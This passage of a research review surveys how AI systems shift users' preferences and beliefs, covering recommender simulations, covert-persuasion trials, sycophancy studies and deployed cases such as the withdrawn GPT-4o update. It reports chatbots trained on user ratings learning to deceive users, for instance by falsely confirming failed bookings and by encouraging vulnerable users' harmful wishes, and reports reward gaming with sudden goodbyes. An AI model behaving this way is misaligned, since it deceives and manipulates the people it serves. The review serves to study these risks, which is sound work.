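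A much simpler recommender, which picked sources at random for the first third of the articles and then stuck with whichever had the most clicks per article, got about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training led to polarization even though the gain was so small. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the simpler recommender would also polarize the user a little: about three of its first ten articles, chosen at random, would come from the opposing side.

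The experiment also used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy eventually, whereas large recommenders use neural networks without that guarantee. It therefore shows that polarizing people is the best strategy in this small world and that a system can learn it from clicks alone, but a commercial recommender with millions of articles might never learn it.

### Penalizing the change

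If a recommender can learn to change people, perhaps its developer can predict the change and penalize it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this two years before some of them wrote the DR-MDP paper. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users picked. The experiment used 10,000 simulated histories of ten choices each.
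2. Train a model to infer a user's next preferences from her history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the training checks whether the inferred preferences predict her next choice.
3. Use the model to simulate how users would change under a new recommender, before anyone deploys it.
4. Repeat the simulation with a recommender that offers items at random. The result is the baseline, which the researchers call natural preference shifts.
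5. Train the new recommender to produce engagement, with a penalty for moving users away from the baseline and from their initial preferences.

The model represents an item x and a user's preferences u as lists of numbers. Engagement is u · x, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. It is high when the item has the features the user likes.

The penalty depends on how much more the user values her choices than she would have with other preferences. If u_t is what she prefers at step t under the recommender, v_t is what she would have preferred under the baseline, and x_t is the item she picks, the distance between them is

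D = expected value of Σ (u_t · x_t − v_t · x_t)

If the recommender has taught her to love something she would otherwise have disliked, D is large. The researchers calculate the same distance from her initial preferences, u_0. Subtracting a third of each distance from engagement leaves a third of each of three terms, so the recommender's goal becomes

maximize the expected value of Σ (u_t · x_t + u_0 · x_t + v_t · x_t)

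The system has to find items that the user likes now, would have liked at the start, and would have liked if she had been shown random items.

To model users, the researchers adapted an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences. A user moves toward preferences she expects the recommender to satisfy, judging by what it has shown her, but gives some weight to what she likes now. The researchers also made users choose less randomly in two regions of the preference space. A recommender could get more engagement from users in those regions, so the design gave it an incentive to move them there.

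The table gives the average total scores over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

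Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender gathered users in one region and kept them engaged there with items they would initially have scored slightly below zero. The one-step recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both baselines. Engagement fell by about 30%, a loss that the paper describes as slight but that would probably matter to a company.

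The penalized recommender's high sum isn't surprising, since the researchers trained it to maximize that sum. Training on the learned model of users, without access to the true rules, worked almost as well, with a sum of 15.52, which is a more useful result. The learned model overestimated one unpenalized recommender's sum, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked that recommender below the penalized ones.

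Carroll and colleagues would have preferred to use as a baseline someone who knows all the available content and chooses freely from it. Nobody has data on such a person, so they used random recommendations instead. The penalty also discourages welcome changes. If one good book would lead someone to love astronomy, but random recommendations would rarely include that book, the penalty counts against recommending it. And because the researchers designed the simulation so that influencing users would benefit the system, its results can't show how often influence has that benefit on real platforms.

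### Chatbots trained on thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same question in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the chatbot on both.

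The simulated users rewarded bad behavior in four settings:

- In therapy-like conversations, they gave high ratings to replies that supported a harmful wish.
- When they asked for a booking, the booking tool always failed, and they disliked hearing about it.
- When they asked whether to try something risky, those who went ahead had a good experience and rated later replies higher.
- When they asked about politics, they liked agreement.

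Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging harmful wishes, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agreeing with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one over three times the size of the Llama model, also developed harmful behavior.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% were vulnerable users, who rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It had a short description of each user, which hinted at whether the person was gullible. In a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only clue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use it. When the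 descriptions and opening messages gave no clue, it used the conversation itself but was less accurate, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the false claims, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were vulnerable the scores were the same as before training, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

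These results are weaker evidence about changing preferences than they might seem. The advice setting comes closest to induced preference change, because what the user does after the advice affects her later ratings. In the other three settings, the simulated users' standards stay the same throughout, and the chatbot learns which replies exploit them. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behavior "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, which would give a chatbot more time to change someone. Training became unstable, and harmful behavior did not increase much. This was probably due to a limit of the training method, so the result doesn't show that long conversations are safe.

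Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because only a few real users need to resemble the vulnerable simulated users. This argument is good as long as those few give feedback about as readily as everyone else.

### Longer conversations, fixed users

Since 2024, researchers have tried to make feedback harder to game. *RLHS* (2025) has evaluators rate a chatbot's advice only after they see the simulated results of following it. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. Delaying the rating should help against a false booking confirmation, which the user would discover on arriving at the hotel. Like the final reward objective, it would help less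 if the chatbot had changed what the user wants.

Evidence from a working chat product also supports part of the 2024 result. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models built to predict whether a user will give a thumbs up were unsuitable as a direct training target. People often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so the predictions favored flattery. People also tended not to rate clarifying questions, which made long, final-sounding answers look better. The predictions are now used only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers.

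Simulated users have become a regular part of training. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes several recent methods that train an AI agent through whole conversations with a language model playing the user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used records of real conversations to train simulated users that produce private thoughts and a rating at every turn. Chatbots trained on these ratings did about as well as those trained on scores from a separate judge model, with less than half the computation for that stage.

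In some of this work, simulated users have preferences that can't change. *PB-GRPO* (2026) gives each user a hidden preference, which the chatbot has up to eight rounds to discover. The chatbot can earn reward by discovering the preference but not by altering it. This removes one danger from the training, perhaps unintentionally, but it also means the training can't show whether the finished chatbot changes real people. Simulators that learn from real conversations, like those of Naous and colleagues, might reproduce how people's reactions shift as they talk. If so, a chatbot trained on the simulators' ratings could earn reward by causing the shift.

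A system can also misbehave when its users' preferences stay fixed. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model can gradually become misaligned through repeated training on its own output, even when nobody rewards bad behavior. In one experiment, the researchers continuously updated a chatbot on feedback from simulated users who were friendly, asked for nothing harmful and accepted refusals. The model playing those users was frozen, so any harm that developed would have to come from the chatbot's own training rather than from changes in the users' preferences.

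All of these experiments also depend on how closely the language model playing the user resembles a real person. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared real and simulated users talking to the same kinds of chatbot. Real users were less sycophantic than the chatbots, while simulated users were more sycophantic, and the simulated users' flattery rose quickly after the first turn. When a real user flattered more, the chatbot flattered more in its next reply, but when a simulated user did so, the chatbot flattered less. An experiment with simulated users could therefore be wrong even about the direction in which a conversation slowly changes.

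### A population with assistants that remember

The remaining simulation involves no training. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero assume that assistants influence people and calculate what would happen to a society in which everyone has their own assistant. Their standard population has 1,000 people. Each person's values are a point V in a 60-dimensional space. The assistant keeps a record M of those values, and another point E represents the values that would serve the person best in current conditions.

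At every step, the assistant moves its record a fraction λ of the way toward the person's current values. The person's values change for four reasons. They vary a little at random, move toward the average of the person's social contacts, move toward E as the person learns from experience, and move toward the assistant's record. The last two changes are

w(E − V) + α(M − V)

where w is the speed of learning and α is what the paper calls alignment strength. The name is misleading, as the paper half admits, because α measures how strongly the assistant pulls a person back toward her own past values. An assistant could know someone's values perfectly and have an α of zero.

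Suppose conditions change at a constant speed. Leaving out random variation and social contacts, the person ends up behind E by a number of steps equal to

(α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's standard values of 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w, a person whose assistant exerts no pull is 20 steps behind. A pull of α = 0.1 increases the lag to 40 steps, and α = 0.5 increases it to 120. The assistant's record stays 10 steps behind the person however strong the pull is. In the model, people use an assistant less when its record doesn't match their values, so a stronger pull doesn't make them use it less. The paper calls this a trust trap.

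The simulation also included sudden changes, such as a new technology that makes old habits useless. Populations with a stronger pull took longer to recover, especially when the assistants updated their records slowly. In one run with an α of 0.5, people still had badly outdated values at the end and were still using their assistants heavily. The paper describes this population as trapped, but the run ended 120 steps after the change. Under the paper's equations and standard settings, half the gap between people's values and the new conditions closes in about 14 steps with no pull, 25 steps with an α of 0.1 and 80 steps with an α of 0.5. If conditions then stay the same, everyone's values eventually catch up, so the lock-in here is a long delay, though in a real society a long enough delay could do lasting damage.

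The delay can also spread to institutions. In another version of the model, conditions partly follow what people already value, as laws follow public opinion. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn, society changes at half its outside speed when the assistants exert no pull, at a third of that speed when α is 0.1, and at a seventh when α is 0.5.

Weakening the pull after a sudden change helped people adapt, but if the assistant's record stayed out of date, the pull drew them back toward their old values once it returned to normal. Updating the record faster as well largely prevented this. A real assistant would have trouble making either adjustment, because both depend on knowing how far a person's values are from the ones that would serve her best.

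The model also assumes that moving toward E is always good. Wellbeing is higher the closer people's values are to E, so anything that slows this movement makes them worse off by definition. The paper acknowledges that some changes in values are harmful. If a society were abandoning its protections for human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might help them, but this would count as a loss in the model.

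## Experiments on how far AI systems change what people think and want

Simulated users change however their designers decide, so researchers have run randomized experiments to measure how much AI systems change what real people think and want. These experiments compare people using different AI systems, or none.

What an experiment measures matters as much as the size of the effect it finds. Some experiments measure factual beliefs, and others measure policy opinions, which mix beliefs with values. A few measure people's preferences about their own lives, such as whom to ask for advice or how much to use AI. These preferences are the closest to what the earlier and later Alice disagree about.

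### Open persuasion on policy

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to that comparison group, and how much further the AI moved it.

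| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

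The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. The coaching tool let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in their own study. By that comparison, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted the effect on opinion, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate, so some presumably changed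 their opinions because of false beliefs, as Alice does when her assistant misinforms her about the diagnosis.

In a further experiment, people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

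AI probably shifts opinions more when they are less settled. PsyPost reports that conversations of about six minutes with an AI moved Americans' support for presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100. That is well below the AI's effect on British policy questions, though the conversations were also shorter. Four points is still a lot for a campaign. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

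### Eight weeks of covert argument

People who worry about AI influence often have something slower in mind, such as an assistant that slants its everyday answers for months. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with web search, voice and file upload, and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they assigned 3,160 people at random to three groups:

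- The covert group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- The control group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- The open-persuasion group also kept the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

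The treatment lasted eight weeks, and the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week.

Covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If answers follow a bell curve, the covert shift would take someone from the middle of the public to about the 51st percentile, and the open one would take them to about the 64th. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert argument would shift the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The data for covert argument are consistent with anything from a small shift in the opposite direction to a gain of nearly 4 points.

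*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The covert chatbot had trouble getting people to do either. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the covert group had never encountered basic income, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of the group finished the experiment without seeing it mentioned.

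The covert average therefore includes many people who never received the argument. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instructions affected people only through those conversations, dividing by that share gives the effect on the people they reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity explains only part of the difference. The covert arguments were also short. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, usually within an answer about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

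Secrecy seems to matter less. In an earlier test, the researchers paid people from the same participant pool to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, even though participants hadn't been told about the slant. In this test, however, the whole discussion was about social media.

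There was little sign that small effects added up, as they would have to for influence to be gradual in the way people fear. Weekly surveys detected no difference between the covert group and the others, and no clear upward trend. People whose usual topics offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose topics offered few, yet they moved no further. The effect may have faded between conversations. It was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one within a week. This comparison is only suggestive because the groups depend on what people chose to talk about during the experiment, but it fits the panel evidence that attitudes often return to a settled position.

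A company could argue more often or more forcefully, but users might notice. Even with this restrained version, people in the covert group rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the control group. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade, and its users wouldn't know they were in a study.

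The experiment is good evidence that hidden instructions can't easily swing opinion on a policy people seldom discuss. It is weaker evidence about subjects people discuss with an assistant every day, such as their marriage, because each conversation gives the assistant another chance to influence them.

### Writing assistants that take a side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions as they wrote from an assistant, a version of GPT-3 that favored one side. In a survey shortly afterward, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Assistants on either side shifted opinions toward their own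 side by about 0.2 standard deviations. Most people who received suggestions thought they were balanced, including more than half of those whose own view the assistant opposed.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others tested the idea again with newer models and 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that opinions shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment, which was about standardized testing. Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could confirm that individuals' opinions had changed.

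This half-point shift is almost exactly the size of the one after the open conversation about basic income, also on a five-point scale, though here nobody was openly arguing. Together with the social media test, this suggests that sustained attention to a subject matters more than whether the persuasion is open. Warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that policy messages were just as persuasive when labeled as AI-written. However, Velez and colleagues cite experiments in which perceived bias or a short lesson about AI did weaken persuasion, so the form of the warning may matter.

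Participants answered these surveys soon after the writing task. If they constructed their preferences while answering, an essay full of one side's arguments could have shifted their answers without having a lasting effect.

### Changing the feed

Social media feeds influence people mainly by choosing what they see. During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run randomized experiments on the feeds of consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers found no significant change in polarization or political knowledge. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan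 and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users and cut what some of them saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes.

Later experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, spent ten days showing 1,256 people either more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party. This changed how warmly they felt toward that party by about 2 points out of 100. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved some policy opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back, apparently because users kept following the conservative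 activists they had begun to follow.

That asymmetry could help explain the null results from 2020, because most Facebook users had used the algorithm for years and removing it for three months would not undo its earlier effects. The platforms and content also differ, so this is only one possible explanation. The outcomes differ too, since turning on X's algorithm changed opinions on particular issues without making people significantly more hostile to the other party.

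### Beliefs about facts

AI systems can also change what people believe on questions with a right answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or happy, then saw a biased AI's judgment. They switched their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Over 300 trials, their own judgments became more biased.

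An AI can distort beliefs without giving any false information. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. When the AI chose examples to fit a person's current guess, fewer people found the rule, but people still grew more confident. More people found it when they saw random examples that obeyed the rule, because some contradicted their guesses. Even with an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation over three rounds.

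### Sycophancy and personal choices

A sycophantic chatbot can change what people intend to do after a conflict. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 1.03 points more convinced that they were in the right than the other group, and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict.

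Since these experiments compared sycophantic replies with non-sycophantic ones, part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people less certain. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a test with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is compatible with the finding about conflicts, because the comparison was milder and a person can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

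Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, in which most participants discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. People still preferred to take their problems to friends and family rather than the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although it spent no less time with other people. Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations, several times larger than the effect of eight weeks of covert political argument, perhaps because every conversation was about the participant's own life and the chatbot's influence didn't depend on a relevant topic coming up.

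When another 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. If three weeks of use also makes friends seem less satisfying by comparison, later choices could favor the sycophantic chatbot even more.

### Coming to want a companion

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether using a friendly AI makes people want more of it. They altered the internal activity of a Llama model, by an amount they could adjust, to make it behave more or less like someone seeking a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. A separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation.

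At first, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones. Yet people who used the warm versions ended the month 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship than those who used the cold ones, after adjusting for initial interest. They also reported more sadness when conversations ended. For 23% of all participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one.

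The increased interest in AI companionship is probably the clearest experimental case of induced preference change in this literature, because the preference is for the same product that produced it. However, the comparison is between warm models and deliberately cold ones, so part of the difference might come from a month with a cold chatbot putting some people off AI companionship. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. This suggests that repetition matters, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the one-conversation and four-week studies.

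Users of the warm versions also moved 4.9 points toward believing that AI systems really are conscious, although most still thought they were not. Warmth had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health over the month, and people did not find the warm versions more helpful.

Engagement, attachment and demand for companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level. The change in ratings over the month may be the most useful result for developers, because a preference dataset made from first conversations would record the 11-point lead and overstate how much people enjoy a warm model once they know it.

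### How long the changes last

Few of these experiments followed people after the treatment ended. The ones that did found considerable fading.

| Influence | Effect at first | Effect later | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argues about a policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |
| A human argues about a policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable | 5 to 10 months |
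| AI's lead over canvassers in donations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 14.7 points | 1.4 points, not detectable | About 4.5 months |
| Slanted discussion of social media (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 standard deviations | 3 weeks |

The 1.9-point shift that remained after a single 14-minute conversation is small but hard to dismiss as politeness toward the researchers. Even a fading effect can matter if the influence continues. For example, if each weekly conversation moves someone by 2 points and 80% of any earlier shift survives to the following week, the total shift approaches 2 / (1 − 0.8), or 10 points, and stays there as long as the conversations go on. These numbers are made up, and the formula assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. Extra exposure to covert political argument had no extra effect, which counts against that assumption.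 With companions, however, a month of use had an effect that one conversation did not.

### Years, whole societies and second thoughts

The longest of these treatments lasted three months, but people may use assistants for decades. Researchers would struggle to run a randomized trial for that long, because participants would switch products and the products themselves would change. Effects that take years to develop, or that begin in childhood, would not appear in these results.

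A randomized trial also misses changes shared by both groups. If AI companions changed what everyone expects from a friend, the people assigned to no AI would pick up the new expectation from those around them, and the difference between the groups would shrink. Something like this may have happened on Chatbot Arena, where people who arrived later already had higher standards at their first vote. The feed experiments have the same limitation because they changed some users' feeds while politicians, newspapers and friends kept responding to the algorithm.

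Researchers also can't tell from the size of a shift whether the person would endorse it. In the second autocomplete experiment, some participants learned immediately after writing that the suggestions had been biased, but their attitudes stayed as far from their starting point as everyone else's. They may have considered the arguments and found them good, or they may have been unable to tell which part of their opinion came from the assistant and so couldn't correct for it. To find out, researchers could ask people both before and after the influence whether they approve of it, as in Pettigrew's test for nudges. This would add only a few questions to the surveys participants already fill in.

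## Evidence from deployed systems

Some people have used chatbots since 2022, far longer than any of the experiments lasted. Company records and public collections of conversations cover much more of that time, and many more people, than the experiments do. But the models, the users and what they asked for all changed at once, and there is usually no comparison group.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

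On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much each change contributed.

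OpenAI's tests before launch missed the update's sycophancy, and none of them specifically measured it. Automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. OpenAI later called that decision wrong, began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when user tests look good.

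OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Weighting long-term satisfaction should help against flattery that people tire of, but it should help less if a model changes what satisfies them.

The episode shows a model that had been fitted to users' momentary approval, a problem that a user test that counts approval is badly suited to catching. It doesn't show that users' preferences changed. The update was available for only a few days, and OpenAI published no comparison of the same people's preferences before and after. Users may have already liked agreement before the update.

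In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a heart to a reply from the company's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, with a different weight on this prediction in each, and randomly assigned users to one of them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

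| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user wasn't leaving. Random assignment shows that the training caused the larger increase in hearts. The smaller increase is doubtful because the calculation treated every prompt as independent, even though one user could send many.

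People may have given more hearts only because the new replies suited tastes they already had. To test whether those tastes had changed, Meta would have needed to give all three groups the same chatbot afterward and see whether they still reacted differently.

### Asking a chatbot to judge and decide

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for signs that conversations were distorting what people believe, value and do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models do the reading. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

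- The chatbot could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot.
- The user could hand over value judgments, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- The user could hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner.

Sharma and colleagues call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did next. Severe risk to beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe cases of the other two risks were rarer. When moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of the risks, compared with under 1% of those on software development. These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on the four-level scale, one level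 separates moderate from severe.

The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some people regretted sending a message the chatbot had drafted, with comments like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases for value judgments, the category closest to induced preference change. But their method could detect a case only if the user recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, which someone whose values had gradually shifted would probably not do.

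Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average in conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments, partly because regret counted as one of those signs.

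Training directly on such ratings could therefore reward risky replies. But when the researchers tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 invented prompts, choosing its highest-scoring answers made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released new models, but the change was too gradual for the release alone to explain. People were also bringing more personal topics to Claude, but risk rose within the riskiest topics too, so the mix of topics can't fully explain the increase.

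Sharma and colleagues could not rule out changes in who left ratings or in how openly people discussed their troubles. As the models made fewer obvious mistakes, people may also have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations, which would leave a larger share of troubling ones in the sample. The study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether any one person changed.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) followed individuals in *LLMs as Oracles*. They built software that labels a person's ChatGPT or Claude history, and 52 Americans shared the labels for 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The software separated personal questions that ask the AI for a verdict, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", from those that ask for help thinking, such as what might make a manager's criticism fair.

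Requests for a verdict became more common overall, but the later months also included people who weren't in the earlier ones, so the researchers compared each person with their own past. The odds that a personal question was a request for a verdict rose by 40% a year (plausible range 20% to 63%). At that rate, someone who asked for a verdict in half of their personal questions would do so in 58% of them after one year and 73% after three.

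This is good evidence that these people's behavior changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. Their preferences may have stayed the same, and they may have asked for verdicts more often because better models made it more sensible to do so. The participants were also unusual. Of 932 people who began the recruitment survey, 139 met the requirements, which included regular personal use of AI, and 52 finished. Requests for a verdict stayed flat as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the AI to write fewer personal messages for them. That share also showed no significant trend between April 2023 and May 2024 in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

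The chatbots themselves may encourage requests for a verdict. In records from a longer study of 1,015 people, those who had used a sycophantic or biased model made more of these requests. The 52 donors also underestimated how often they made them, and many were unhappy when they found out. They may not have meant to form the habit, but they may also have been reacting to the software's unflattering label for it, "Tell me what to think or do".

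### Chatbot words in human speech

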